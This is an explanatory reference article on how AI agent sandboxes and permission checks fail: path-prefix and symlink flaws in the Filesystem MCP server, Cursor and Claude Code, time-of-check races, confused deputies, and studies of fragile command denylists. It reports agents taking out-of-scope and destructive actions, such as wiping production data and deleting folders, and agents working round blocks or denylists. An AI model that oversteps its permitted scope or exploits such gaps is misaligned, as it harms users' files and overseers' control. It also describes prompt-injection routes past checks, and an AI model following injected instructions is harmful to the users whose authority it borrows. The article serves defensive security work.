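# Canonicalization and time-of-check bugs in sandboxes for AI agents

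## How an agent's actions are checked, and three old ways such checks fail

Canonicalization bugs and time-of-check bugs are flaws in the code that decides what a program may access. Most files, commands and network addresses can be written in more than one way. Canonicalization converts these variants to one standard form before comparing them with a rule. A canonicalization bug lets a forbidden item through because the check interprets its name differently from the program that acts on it. In a time-of-check bug, the check's result is correct, but the item changes before it is used. In the related confused deputy problem, someone who lacks the authority to do something gets a program that legitimately has it to act for them.

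All three kinds of failure are decades old, but they matter again because of AI agents, which are language models that act through tools such as a shell, a file editor or a browser. An agent often works on a computer that also holds its user's passwords and private documents, and the checks that keep the agent away from these can fail in the same three ways.

### One tool call, from the model to the disk

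A language model produces only text. When that text contains a request to use a tool (a tool call), the software around the model, called the harness, carries out the request and returns the result. Suppose a user asks an agent to write a shopping list from a folder of recipes, and the model outputs a call to read `soup.txt`. Before the harness opens the file, its permission layer allows the call, blocks it or prompts a person to decide.

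Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, checks a call in several steps, according to Anthropic's guide for developers. Hooks (small programs that the user or developer has registered) inspect the call first and can block it. Deny rules come next, and they block the call even if a hook has approved it. Then come rules that require asking the user. After that, the session's permission mode may decide. One mode approves file edits inside the working folder, and another approves nearly everything. Allow rules follow. If the call is still undecided, it goes to a function in the developer's own program, which can ask a person. The request for `soup.txt` needs no rule, since Claude Code automatically approves reads inside the working folder.

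These checks don't rely on the model's cooperation. Instructions in a prompt influence what Claude attempts, but they "don't change what Claude Code allows", according to Anthropic's documentation of the permission rules.

When the model asks to run a shell command instead, the permission layer can check only the command's text. Claude Code splits chained commands and checks each part, strips some common wrappers, and asks for approval when it cannot parse the result. But a rule still matches only particular ways of writing a command, so it may miss the same program started in another form. Anthropic warns in its documentation that a deny or ask rule of this kind "isn't a security boundary around the program". Similarly, rules about files cover Claude's built-in file tools and the file commands that Claude Code recognizes, but not a script that opens the file itself.

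The sandbox acts later, when a running command tries to do something such as open a file. The operating system checks that attempt, not the command's text, against the limits on the process. Programs that the command starts inherit the limits. In Claude Code, the sandbox covers only shell commands, according to Anthropic's sandbox guide. The file tools, the hooks and any local MCP servers run outside it. (An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for finding and calling external tools.) As a result, a control on the shell does not automatically cover the file tools, or the reverse, even though both reach the same files, according to guidance from the University of Vermont. The sandbox is also off by default, and if a user turns it on and it cannot start, Claude Code by default runs the commands without it.

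OpenAI describes a similar division in Codex between a sandbox mode, which determines what Codex can technically do, and an approval policy, which determines when it must stop and ask. Teaching slides from UT Austin frame this division as two questions, what the agent can touch and when it must ask, but add that the layers do not map neatly onto the questions. Claude Code's permission rules, for example, answer both. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* argues that a sandbox needs both network and file limits, because without network limits a compromised agent could send out the keys it finds on the disk, and without file limits it could break out of the sandbox and gain network access.

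The remaining check is a person, who gets a prompt showing a description and the text of the command, and can approve it once, approve it for the future or refuse. Like a text rule, a person judges an account of the action before it happens, and an approval that the user saves becomes a text rule for later sessions. Increasingly, another model does this review instead. Claude Code has an automatic mode in which a classifier reviews actions, and OpenAI turns on an automatic reviewer for its own staff's use of Codex, while also requiring the sandbox and approval for unfamiliar network domains.

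### What a check has to get right

Each of these checks starts from a name and reaches a verdict about an object. A little notation makes it easier to see where that goes wrong (it is this reference's own, not the literature's). Call the name in the request *n*. It may be a file path, a command or a network address. At time *t₁* the checker reads *n* and takes it to mean the object *c(n)*. At time *t₂* the action happens, and it lands on the object *u(n)*. The check protects anything only if both of these hold:

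- *c(n)* = *u(n)*: the object checked is the object used.
- The requester has a right to *u(n)*. It is not enough that the tool has one.

There is also an unstated assumption that the rule matches what its author meant. Most research on agents makes the same assumption. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveyed 39 papers and found that every enforcement mechanism in them assumed an honest policy author and did not address mistakes in the policy.

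### Path traversal and link following

Suppose a user, Ana, gives an agent access only to the folder `/home/ana/recipes`. Her home folder also contains `/home/ana/recipes-private`. The checker accepts any path that begins with the characters `/home/ana/recipes`.

The private folder's path begins with those characters, so the checker treats a file in `recipes-private` as being inside the permitted folder. The operating system compares whole folder names, so it opens the file in the private folder. The first condition fails even though nothing has moved, because *c* and *u* are two different ways of reading the same string. The Filesystem MCP server, which many agents have used for file access, contained this mistake.

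This kind of flaw is called path traversal. MITRE's *CWE-22*, an entry in a community-developed catalogue of software and hardware weaknesses, defines it as using outside input to build a path that should stay under a restricted folder but can resolve to somewhere else. The usual cause is a path element with a special meaning, especially "..", which means "the folder above". One of MITRE's examples is a check that accepts any path starting with the safe folder's name followed by a slash. The slash would have protected Ana's private folder, but the check still fails because the rest of the path can use ".." to leave the safe folder. MITRE recommends converting a path to its canonical form before validating it. Deleting the suspicious parts is a poor substitute, since what remains after one deletion can itself be dangerous.

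(Canonicalizing first would not have helped Ana, it should be said. The path to her private folder is already in standard form. Her checker also needs to compare folder by folder and not letter by letter.)

The entry lists one technology in which the weakness is "often prevalent", and it is AI and machine learning.

A symbolic link, a file-system entry that points to another file or folder, causes the same trouble without any special characters in the path. `recipes/soup.txt` may point to something in `recipes-private`, and a folder-by-folder comparison would pass it. MITRE's *CWE-59*, in the catalogue since 2006, describes the flaw as a failure to stop a filename from identifying a link to an unintended resource. The checker therefore has to examine both the path and where it leads. Claude Code's file tools now do this. According to Anthropic's documentation, an allow rule applies only if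 the requested path and the file it resolves to both match, while a deny rule applies if either one does. That asymmetry seems right, because it settles any disagreement between the two against the request.

### Races between check and use

Resolving the link establishes only where it points at that moment. Suppose Ana's checker now compares paths folder by folder and follows links, and `soup.txt` starts out as an ordinary recipe.

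| Moment | What happens | What `recipes/soup.txt` refers to |
|---|---|---|
| *t₁* | The checker follows the name and approves it | A soup recipe |
| Between | Another process replaces the file with a symbolic link | A file in `recipes-private` |
| *t₂* | The tool opens the same name | A file in `recipes-private` |

The first condition fails because the name refers to one thing at *t₁* and another at *t₂*, even though the checker made no error at *t₁* and reads names the same way the tool does. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use bug, or TOCTOU (TOCTTOU in older texts). The agent software OpenClaw had a bug of this kind.

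Bishop and Dilger (1996), in *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses*, traced the idea to two American research projects of the 1970s and identified two conditions that must both hold for such a bug to be exploitable. The programming condition is that the program leaves a gap between a check and an action that relies on it. The environmental condition is that somebody untrusted can use that gap to change what the check established, so a race in a folder that no attacker can alter is a bug that can't be exploited.

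They also showed how much the environmental condition takes in. Write *w(I, o)* for the statement that an untrusted user can change what the name *o* refers to during the interval *I*. For a file *f* that a program reaches through the folders *d₁* to *dₙ*,

*w(I, d₁/…/dₙ/f) = w(I, d₁) ∨ … ∨ w(I, dₙ) ∨ w(I, f)*

where ∨ means "or". One replaceable folder anywhere along the path is enough. For coding agents that is an uncomfortable result, because an agent's working folder is a place where the agent's own commands can write. Claude Code's sandbox permits such writes by default, and an agent that could not write there would be of little use. Inside the workspace, then, the environmental condition holds more or less by design whenever the agent is the party nobody trusts, and safety has to come from closing the gap.

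Shortening the gap between the check and the use may make an attack harder, but MITRE's *CWE-367*, the catalogue's entry for these races, states that it "will not fix the problem". The program needs to avoid looking up the path again after the check. Bishop and Dilger contrasted a path, which the system looks up afresh at each use, with a file descriptor, a reference that the system provides when it opens a file and that stays attached to that file. If the program opens the file once, then checks and uses it through the descriptor, no other process can swap in a different file. Another process may still change the file's contents, which is a separate problem. Claude Code takes a related precaution: when one of its file tools opens an approved file, the tool confirms that the path still leads to the location that the permission check approved.

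Bishop and Dilger proved that no procedure can decide for every program whether it contains an exploitable race of this kind. Their prototype scanner reported 24 suspicious gaps in sendmail, a widely used mail program, and five remained after they checked the list by hand. Some races don't involve links, and some link problems aren't races. MITRE warns in its entry that races without links are rarely reported but probably occur, particularly in code written to be secure.

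### The confused deputy

A check can fail even when the checker and the tool identify the same object. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) recounts a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler kept statistics about its own use in a file in its home directory, so the operating system let it write to any file there. The same directory held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write there, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

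In the notation, *c(n)* and *u(n)* were both the billing file, and nothing changed between *t₁* and *t₂*. The second condition failed because the system tested the compiler's right to the file but not the user's. As Hardy put it, the compiler "serves two masters", and it had no way to specify on whose behalf it was opening a given file.

Hardy considered the obvious repairs and found fault with each. The compiler could have refused names in its own directory, but that directory had no name yet when its programmers wrote the output code, and some users might have had a legitimate reason to write there. It could have refused the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and more would be added. Tymshare later let a program choose which of its two authorities to use for a request, but soon found applications that needed more than two. By then the rule for when a program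 could open a file contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

Hardy's preferred answer was the capability, a single token that both identifies an object and carries the right to use it. The user gives the compiler a capability for the output file, so the compiler never handles a name. A user who has no right to the billing file has no capability for it to give. According to GNU's short entry on the problem, confusion becomes possible when designation and authorization are separated. A capability prevents this confusion much as a file descriptor prevents races, by removing the name *n* that two parties could read differently.

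However, Hardy reported that systems which added capabilities to traditional permissions sometimes got more of the disadvantages of both than the benefits. Confused deputy attacks were also described informally long before they were defined formally. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk gave what they describe as the first formal characterization, in a programming-language setting, of a program free of such attacks. They also proved that access control and capabilities are fundamentally different, so a designer cannot assume that one can replace the other.

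### When the requester is a model

In Hardy's example, a customer typed the filename, and in Bishop and Dilger's examples, the attacker was a user with an account on the machine. With an agent, the names come from a language model. There are two quite different reasons a model might produce a name that gets past a check.

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read, such as a web page or a code repository, and the model follows them. The injected agent is a confused deputy because it uses the user's authority to carry out a stranger's instructions. The model receives both the user's and the stranger's instructions as text, and a permission layer that receives the resulting tool call can't reliably tell whose request it is. The layer can check whether the user has the right to take the action, but not reliably whether the requester does.

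This threat is no longer theoretical. Pwn2Own, a contest that pays researchers for demonstrating unknown flaws, added a category for coding agents at its Berlin event in 2026. Rashidi reports that each entry had to work through material the contestant controlled, during ordinary use of the agent. The organizers excluded attacks that needed an unsafe mode and manipulations of the model that crossed no security boundary. The three targets were Claude Code, Codex and the code editor Cursor, and contestants demonstrated real vulnerabilities in all of them. A single bug in how Codex neutralized special elements in its input was enough to compromise it. This kind of bug is closely related to path traversal.

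The other reason, the agent working round an obstacle, needs no attacker. A user asks for a working program, a check blocks one of the steps, and the model looks for another route. Harnesses already provide a sanctioned way to do this. When Claude Code's sandbox blocks a network connection, the harness names the refused host in the result, and Claude may then ask to run the command again outside the sandbox. Depending on the settings, the user or a classifier approves the retry, and the most permissive mode requires no approval. According to Anthropic's guide, an allow rule that matches the command also approves the retry, so a rule someone wrote to avoid a few prompts can let the command run outside the sandbox without one. Administrators can switch the retry off. What an agent does when it has no sanctioned route left depends on the model's behavior as well as the harness.

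There are fewer measurements of that. Rashidi's survey includes one study that measured how often agents took benign actions outside the scope of their task under realistic prompting, and the rate reached 17.1%. None of the surveyed papers on access control or capabilities addressed this behavior. The figure shows that agents exceed their instructions even with no attacker present, but it is not a bypass rate, because an unrequested action may not bypass any check.

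The two threats call for different evidence and, in some cases, different defenses. When a researcher uses a malicious repository to get through a check, this shows that the hole exists and that an outsider can reach it, but not whether a model would ever find it unprompted. An experiment in which a model gets around a block to finish its work shows that the model will look for a way out, but not whether an outsider could direct it there. A filter that detects hostile instructions doesn't stop an agent whose only instructions came from its user, whereas a limit that the operating system enforces on the object itself applies to both threats.

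## Folder limits checked as text: the Filesystem MCP server

The Filesystem server, one of the reference MCP servers that Anthropic maintains, lets an agent such as Claude Desktop list folders, read and write files, and create folders. The user names one or more "allowed directories" in the agent's configuration, and the server should refuse every request outside them. In March 2025 Elad Beber, a researcher at the security company Cymulate, found two ways past that limit. Beber's *EscapeRoute* traces both to a single function that checked paths.

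Only that checking code enforced the folder limit. The server runs with the rights of whoever started it, so the operating system will let it open any file that person can open. Unless the user has confined the server in some other way, nothing else keeps a request that gets past the check within the allowed folders.

An attacker first needs a way to make the agent call the server's tools. In Beber's demonstration, a user with few rights on a Mac typed requests into a Claude app that was running for a more privileged user. Few people let a stranger type into their Claude session. The severity score in GCVE's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025), the official record of one flaw, is based on a more plausible attacker. That attacker works over the network, has no account on the machine and needs only passive involvement from the user, which fits a prompt injection.

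### A prefix in place of a folder

The first flaw, CVE-2025-53110, is the prefix test from the example of Ana's recipes. The test treats any path that begins with a folder's name as being inside that folder.

It is possible to say exactly how far this assumption goes wrong. Write the allowed folder as the list of names *a₁, …, aₖ* and the requested path as *p₁, …, pₘ*. The path is the folder itself, or something inside it, when

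*m* ≥ *k* and *pᵢ* = *aᵢ* for every *i* from 1 to *k*.

The prefix test requires the first *k* − 1 names to match exactly, but in position *k* it accepts any name that begins with *aₖ*. It therefore accepts every path inside the allowed folder. The only outside paths it accepts are items in the same parent folder whose names begin with the allowed folder's name, and anything inside those items. Ana's `recipes-private` is one such item, and `recipes-old` or `recipes.zip` would be too, but the test still rejects her tax folder.

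An attacker therefore needs a neighboring folder with a suitable name, or a way to create one. That condition is easy to meet, given how people name backups and copies. Testing with legitimate requests would not have revealed the flaw, because they all succeed.

### A refusal lost in the error handling

The second flaw, CVE-2025-53109, had a much wider impact. The server tried to handle symbolic links. After the prefix test, it used the operating system to resolve the path to its real destination, and raised an error to refuse the request if that destination was outside the allowed folders.

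The server mishandled that error. When an agent wants to create a new file, the file has no real location yet, so the operating system can't resolve its path. For this case, the programmers had the server check the parent folder instead. But the server did so after any error, including the refusal. It checked the folder that held the link, found that folder acceptable and returned the original path. The file tool then opened the path and followed the link.

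The server found the link's real destination and correctly rejected it, but then ignored the rejection because its programmers had treated every error as a missing file. The mistaken assumption was therefore more about errors than names, though the official record classifies the flaw as link following.

None of the server operations that Beber describes creates links, so an agent with only this server would need help to put the link in place first. In the demonstration, the user with few rights created the link. The server could then read or write any file that its own account could. Beber also ran code by having the server write a file that macOS acts on at login. This file launched the Calculator, but an attacker could choose another program.

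During these tests, when prompted to reflect on its permissions, Claude rechecked the server's list of allowed directories, saw that it had been working in a folder that wasn't on the list, and commented that this might be a "security vulnerability". The comment came too late to prevent the access, but it shows that a model from early 2025 could tell the server's stated limit from its actual one.

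### Scores, versions and repair

Published severity scores for the link flaw differ. Beber gave it 8.4 on CVSS, the standard ten-point scale, and gave the prefix flaw 7.3, in a post that the monitoring service Intruder reproduces. GitHub's advisories give both flaws 7.3, according to copies in OSV, a public vulnerability database (*GHSA-hc55-p739-j48w*, 2025, for the prefix flaw and *GHSA-q66q-fx2p-7w4m*, 2025, for the link flaw). On July 2, 2025, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, called the technical impact of the link flaw partial and recorded no exploitation. Beber's warning of a possible "full system takeover" applies to a server that runs with administrator rights, so it is closer to CISA's assessment than it sounds.

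Beber reported both flaws on March 30, 2025, the day of their discovery. Anthropic acknowledged the report on May 1 and released a patch on July 1. Version 2025.7.1 repairs both. (For the older numbering, GitHub's advisories put the repair in 0.6.3 while the official records, including INCIBE's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025), put it in 0.6.4, so the newer number is the safer one to check for.)

A sound check resolves the path, compares it name by name, and falls back on the parent folder only when the operating system reports that the file does not exist. It refuses access on any other error. Beber also advises running the server with no more rights than it needs. That seems wise even with a correct check, since the operating system then limits the damage from the next mistake.

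### The same mistake in other tools

Beber found the prefix comparison in Claude Code as well. According to the official record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-54794*, versions before 0.2.111 compared prefixes instead of canonical paths, which could let an attacker reach files outside the working folder. The attacker needed a folder whose name began with the working folder's name, or the ability to create one, and also had to get untrusted content into the model's context, which amounts to prompt injection. GitHub's advisory, which OSV's *GHSA-pmw4-pwvc-3hx2* (2025) reproduces, scores the flaw at 7.7. GitLab lists 9.1, but it uses an older version of the scale, and the score is for an attack that needs no action from the user.

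Claude Code also mishandled links. If a user had forbidden a file but Claude Code had access to a link to it, Claude Code could read the file through the link without triggering the rule, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-25724* (2026). Anthropic has since fixed this.

The code editor Cursor requires the user's approval before its agent changes certain configuration files, including the one that lists the MCP servers to start. Lakera, the security company whose researcher Brett Gustafson reported the flaw, explains that Cursor's comparison of file names was case-sensitive. macOS and Windows ignore case by default. Cursor therefore treated a protected name with different capitals as an ordinary new file and didn't request approval, but the operating system wrote to the protected file. Because these files determine what Cursor runs, a prompt injection could lead to an attacker's code running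 on the machine, according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-59944* (2025). The flaw affected versions up to 1.6.23.

Cursor 1.7 puts paths into a standard form and ignores capitals when it compares them. Ignoring capitals is the cautious choice for a rule that protects files, because at worst Cursor shows an unnecessary prompt on a file system where capitals matter. In a rule that grants access, ignoring capitals on such a system would also open a second folder whose name differs only in its capitals. The correct way to normalize a name therefore depends on what the rule is for and which file system will read the name.

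The fix to the editor did not cover Cursor's separate command-line agent, which had a similar flaw in versions up to 1.7. According to GCVE's *CVE-2025-61593* (2025), the agent's fix was in the source code on October 3, 2025, but had not yet been released.

A better syntax check fixed this vulnerability, so Lakera's conclusion that guardrails should be designed around intent and not syntax goes further than the case supports. The argument may be stronger for lists of forbidden commands, because there are far more ways to write the same command than the same path.

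### A path mistaken for a pattern

*Claude Code Sandbox Escape on macOS*, by Amartya and Sood, describes a variant from July 2026 that affected the sandbox itself. Mistakes about text can still affect a sandbox whose limits are enforced by the operating system, because the operating system has to be given those limits. On macOS, Claude Code generates a policy that sets where a command may write, and it derives part of that policy from the path of the current project.

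Some characters that are legal in macOS folder names are also wildcards in patterns. Claude Code resolved the project's path correctly, but then passed it as plain text to code that checked only the characters to determine whether it was a path or a pattern. That code mistook some folder names containing wildcard characters for patterns, so the policy that macOS enforced covered the wrong files. Permission to write in one folder extended to neighboring projects, and a rule meant to protect those projects' settings could stop matching them.

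As a result, a command inside the sandbox could change a neighboring project's settings, and code could run outside the sandbox when the user next opened that project. The preconditions were fairly narrow. The user had to have turned on both the sandbox and automatic approval of sandboxed commands, and to have trusted a project in a folder with such a name. A second trusted project had to be beside it, and the user had to open that one later. When Amartya and Sood changed only the first folder's name to an ordinary one, the sandbox blocked the write. They report that Anthropic confirmed the behavior and scored it 7.7, but had not yet announced a fixed version.

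Claude Code followed the standard advice to canonicalize first, but this did not prevent the error. After canonicalization, the program no longer kept track of whether the text was a literal path or a pattern. Amartya and Sood recommend storing the two as distinct types, so that later code does not have to infer which one it received.

### What the 7.2% figure counts

The products above are popular enough to attract security researchers. For *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance*, Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025) looked at a wider population of MCP servers. They assembled 1,899 open-source servers, dropped every project with fewer than ten stars on GitHub, and scanned the remaining 583. They reported conventional vulnerabilities in 42 of those, or 7.2%.

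They searched the code with SonarQube, a general-purpose tool that looks for known bad patterns without running the program. Half of the affected servers had exposed credentials, such as an access key left in the source code. The other findings fall into seven groups, including missing access control and insecure connections. None of the groups covers path traversal, so the 7.2% does not measure the share of servers with a faulty folder limit that an agent could escape.

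Path traversal could still be common in MCP servers despite its absence from the results. Hasan and colleagues cite earlier studies that rank it among the most common vulnerabilities in npm and PyPI, the main package collections for JavaScript and Python, and most of the servers they scanned use those languages or the closely related TypeScript. MCP servers are small (the median has about 925 lines), which leaves less room for flaws of any kind, but SonarQube more likely missed this kind. SonarQube also found nothing in the 61 official servers, which companies maintain for their own platforms. This is weak reassurance, because ten days after the study stopped collecting servers, Beber found two serious flaws in a server that Anthropic maintains.

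The study's other security figure, 5.5%, is the share of servers flagged for tool poisoning, an attack that manipulates a model through the tools a server offers it. That is four of the 73 servers on which a different scanner ran successfully. This scanner read only the servers' descriptions of their tools. It did not flag an Apple Notes server that required access to the whole disk and so had almost no folder limit.

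*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) tested 414 MCP servers on the public internet in July 2026 and found 68 reportable vulnerabilities, including path traversal. These figures don't show how common folder escapes are, because the 68 cover several kinds of flaw and one server may have more than one vulnerability. Unlike the servers tested, the Filesystem server also usually runs on the user's own machine.

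### Why resolving the name first is not enough

Resolving a path before checking it fixes the naming error because the same operating system that will later open the file determines where a link or ".." leads. Comparing whole folder names then excludes neighboring folders whose names only start with the same text as the allowed folder's. In the earlier notation, *c(n)* and *u(n)* now agree, provided the path still leads to the same place when the file is opened.

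When the Filesystem server's check succeeded, it returned the resolved path as text, and the operating system had to look that path up again when a tool used it. If someone had replaced a folder in the path with a link in the meantime, the same text would lead somewhere else. Returning the resolved path helps a little, because changes to the original link no longer matter. But it doesn't protect the folders in the resolved path, and Bishop and Dilger showed that one replaceable folder is enough for an attack.

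Checking twice doesn't remove the problem. Jha reports in *Breaking the Workspace Boundary* that a 2026 version of Claude Code resolved the path of a file it was about to edit, later resolved it again and compared the results, but could still write outside the project because the swap came after the second check. Jha recommends extending Bishop and Dilger's file-descriptor approach to the folders on the path, so that the program never has to find them by name again.

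## Lists of forbidden commands: a study of 1,709 denylists

Many users forbid certain commands to stop an agent from deleting files or reading passwords. These rules compare text, as the faulty folder checks did. Folder checks can be fixed by having the operating system work out which file a path leads to, but nothing comparable turns a command into a standard description of its effect.

### Why a command has no standard form

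Part of the trouble is that the shell, the program that interprets commands, can change a command before running it. It fills in variables, expands wildcards and runs any command nested inside another. The program being run may therefore receive different text from what the permission layer checked. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that tried to delete a file named "~". The shell treats an unprotected "~" as the user's home folder, so the agent deleted that folder instead.

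A careful checker can imitate some of this rewriting, but it can do much less about the many different programs that produce the same effect. One program can also have many effects, depending on its arguments, its settings and the files it reads. For example, a build command runs whatever the build scripts contain, including those of any outside software the project relies on. A true standard form would have to describe effects, and by Rice's theorem, no general procedure can determine a program's behavior from its text.

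In the notation used for paths, *n* is now the command's text and *u(n)* is the change the command makes to the computer. A denylist rule matches only a pattern of characters in *n*, so it blocks one way of writing a command but not the other ways of making the same change.

An agent can bypass a denylist without an attacker, and perhaps without intending to. In a forum post titled *Agent Bypasses Denylist*, a Cursor user complained that the agent had started a program on the user's denylist. The agent had written the command in a slightly different form, which the list did not match. Programmers commonly use that form, so the agent may not have been trying to evade the list.

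### How the study worked

Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*, measured how often real denylists have such gaps. They searched GitHub, where many projects publish their agent settings with their code, and found denylists for Claude Code in 24,453 repositories, for the open-source agent OpenCode in 1,253 and for Codex in 142. Their final set has 1,709 lists with 13,332 rules, including a random sample of 1,000 Claude Code lists. Most come from obscure projects; 1,629 of the repositories had fewer than 100 stars.

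To call a list incomplete, Chen and Lin had to know what its author wanted to forbid, and they inferred this from the list itself. They define an operation as a change in the state of the computer, whichever command causes it. (Printing a file counts, because its contents end up in the output.) In slightly simplified terms, for a list *L* and an operation *o*:

- *L* targets *o* if it blocks at least one command that performs *o*.
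- *L* fully blocks *o* if it blocks every command on the computer that performs *o*.
- A bypass is a command that performs a targeted operation and that *L* does not block. If one exists, *L* is fragile for *o*.

One project's list, for example, pairs each of six common programs for displaying or searching text with a pattern for files that often hold passwords. The list is therefore meant to stop those files from being read. Other standard programs also print these files in normal use, so the list is fragile even though every rule works as written. A list that ignores an operation altogether does not count as fragile for that operation, since its author may not have cared about blocking it.

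Chen and Lin studied seven kinds of file operation and built a pipeline, ShellSieve, to find the bypasses. For each program on a standard Debian Linux system, a language model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) read the documentation and proposed arguments that might make the program perform one of the operations on its own. ShellSieve then ran each proposal in a sandbox and checked for the side effect. To test reading, it planted a random token in a file and checked whether the token appeared in the output. To test deletion, it checked whether a planted file was gone. It sent failed proposals back to the model with the error messages, for up to five rounds of repair. Chen and Lin applied the same procedure to the commands on each denylist to establish what the list targeted. The whole run took three hours and cost $25.

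ShellSieve executed every candidate, so no reported bypass depends on the model being right about a program. The model may have missed other bypasses, so the true number could be higher.

### What the range of 69.0% to 98.6% means

For each kind of operation, Chen and Lin divided the number of fragile lists by the number of lists that target the operation. The lowest of the seven results was 69.0% and the highest 98.6%. (The survey by Rashidi attributes the spread to classes of bypass, but what varies is the kind of operation.)

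The percentage is not the chance that a given command gets through. It also gives a list with one gap the same weight as a list with two hundred. The number of missing entries is more informative, and it varies enormously:

| Operation | Fewest missing entries | Average | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a file | 200 | 217 | 222 |
| Write to a file | 5 | 97 | 106 |
| Create a file | 63 | 98 | 180 |
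| Delete a file | 38 | 54 | 58 |
| Copy a file | 27 | 39 | 40 |
| Change permissions | 1 | 3 | 13 |
| Change owner or group | 7 | 11 | 12 |

For reading, completing the list is hopeless, because even the best of the fragile lists lacked 200 entries. For permissions, three additions would finish the job on average, though only on a computer with the same software. (Chen and Lin call these entries commands, but elsewhere they compare only 144 commands in all, so the larger figures may include several ways of calling one program.)

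Popular projects did somewhat better for four of the seven operations, but the rate was at least 44.4% in every group of projects. Only 11 lists came from projects with at least 1,000 stars.

Chen and Lin's evidence for the gaps is stronger than their explanations of them. They found that less widely installed programs are more likely to be bypasses, which fits the idea that denylist authors don't know about them, although the trend almost vanishes for deletion. They also argue that denylist authors deliberately leave out versatile programs, because such programs evade more lists (a median of 664, against 281 for programs with a single use). But a program that performs several operations has more lists to evade. They reject a third explanation, that denylist authors miss programs whose abilities are hidden, because bypasses were far more common among programs whose short user guide mentions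 the operation. That comparison doesn't settle much either, because a program whose guide never mentions deletion, for example, usually can't delete anything and so couldn't have been a bypass.

The inference about what denylist authors wanted is also shaky in places. The study counts a list that forbids an interpreter, a program that runs any code it receives, as targeting several file operations, because the interpreter can perform them all. The list's author may have wanted only to stop unexpected scripts. The Cursor user who complained wanted to stop the agent from starting a server, which was a nuisance but didn't threaten any files.

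One of the gaps was in a list that Anthropic maintains for Claude Code's automatic mode. In that mode, a user's allow rule can let a command skip the classifier's review. The list names programs that can run arbitrary code, so the mode ignores allow rules for them. Chen and Lin found that the list omitted a program present on all common Linux systems. Anthropic had already conceded in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that "any list will inevitably be incomplete".

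If a command gets past a denylist and no allow rule covers it, the harness sends it to a person or a reviewing model for approval. Chen and Lin give little weight to human review because users approve 93% of prompts. That rate is weak evidence of carelessness, since most prompts concern harmless commands, but a later experiment supports their view. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor replaced one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command for each of 1,053 paid testers, and only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful than usual.

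### Whether an incomplete list stops accidents

Chen and Lin assume an attacker who knows the list and uses prompt injection to control which commands the agent proposes. The study shows that most lists are fragile, and a fragile list offers almost no protection against this attacker, who needs only one bypass.

In an accident, nobody is looking for the gap. Suppose *p(c)* is the share of accidents in which the agent uses the command *c*. (The formula is this reference's own.) Then the share of accidents that the list stops is

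Σ *p(c)*, summed over every command *c* that *L* blocks.

A denylist that lacks 54 ways of deleting a file could still stop nearly every accidental deletion if agents nearly always use the familiar one. Chen and Lin did not measure how often agents use each method, so their percentages are weak evidence of how well denylists prevent accidents.

Some evidence suggests that accidents do involve familiar commands. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave agents 500 harmless tasks and recorded actions outside each task's scope. In one task, a user asked for a messy folder to be tidied, and Claude Code deleted everything in it, including the only copy of some production passwords. It used the standard deletion command, which most people would put first on a denylist. Out-of-scope actions occurred in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs in three permissive agent products, and in 0.2%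 to 4.5% of runs in a fourth that asks before continuing.

*Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) describes a similar accident in the author's personal repository. An agent ran a standard command for resetting a project and erased notes that had not yet been saved to the project's history. Denylists are meant to prevent this kind of accident, and the author responded with a filter that inspects every shell command and blocks destructive ones. It is unclear how much the filter helped. Only six of the 118 recorded agent failures were destructive or risky actions, and for four of those the author could not tell whether the same kind of failure came back after a fix.

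Other accidents involve no suspicious command. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt reported incidents offline and paired each with a copy that lacked only the alleged cause. In one incident, an agent from the coding service Replit deleted a company's production database. In the reconstruction, the project's tests used the same database as the live site, so running the tests wiped it. Current models wiped the database in about half of the sessions, and in none of the 15 sessions where the tests had their own database. A denylist would have to forbid running tests to prevent this.

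Of the 72 incidents with real-world harm that Wang and colleagues studied, 62 had no attacker, and the agent had typically missed an ordinary hazard while doing what its task required. A denylist is therefore worth having against the agent's crude mistakes, and it takes very little effort, provided nobody relies on it to stop anything else.

### What 290 reports of misuse describe

Zhong and colleagues reviewed 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing files. The reports cover 13 agent harnesses, and most come from GitHub issues. Of the 290, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate an attack, and 83 describe a weakness with no demonstrated effect. The researchers labeled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label the full set, and then reviewed its work.

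The model took a wrong action in 130 reports and followed an attacker's instructions in 21. Public reports can't provide accident rates, and they probably undercount theft, which victims may never notice. Still, the balance agrees with Wang and colleagues' findings.

Harness failures contributed to 218 reports (the categories overlap). In 77, the weak point was the shell, which rules for the built-in file tools do not cover. In 52, a filter checked a command's text but failed to detect its effect. Of the incidents and attacks with known outcomes, 40% caused losses that nobody could fully repair.

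### Staging changes instead of judging commands

Zhong and colleagues conclude that the file system should enforce the rules, because every program has to go through it to reach a file. They built YoloFS, a layer between the agent's commands and the disk, to do this. ("YOLO mode" is a nickname for letting an agent run without approvals.)

When a command changes a file, YoloFS leaves the original alone and stores the new version separately. It maps each path to its current version, so the agent sees its own changes as if they were real. After each command, YoloFS records a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted. The agent can return to any earlier snapshot. At the end, the user reviews the net changes and commits them to disk or discards them, which the agent cannot do.

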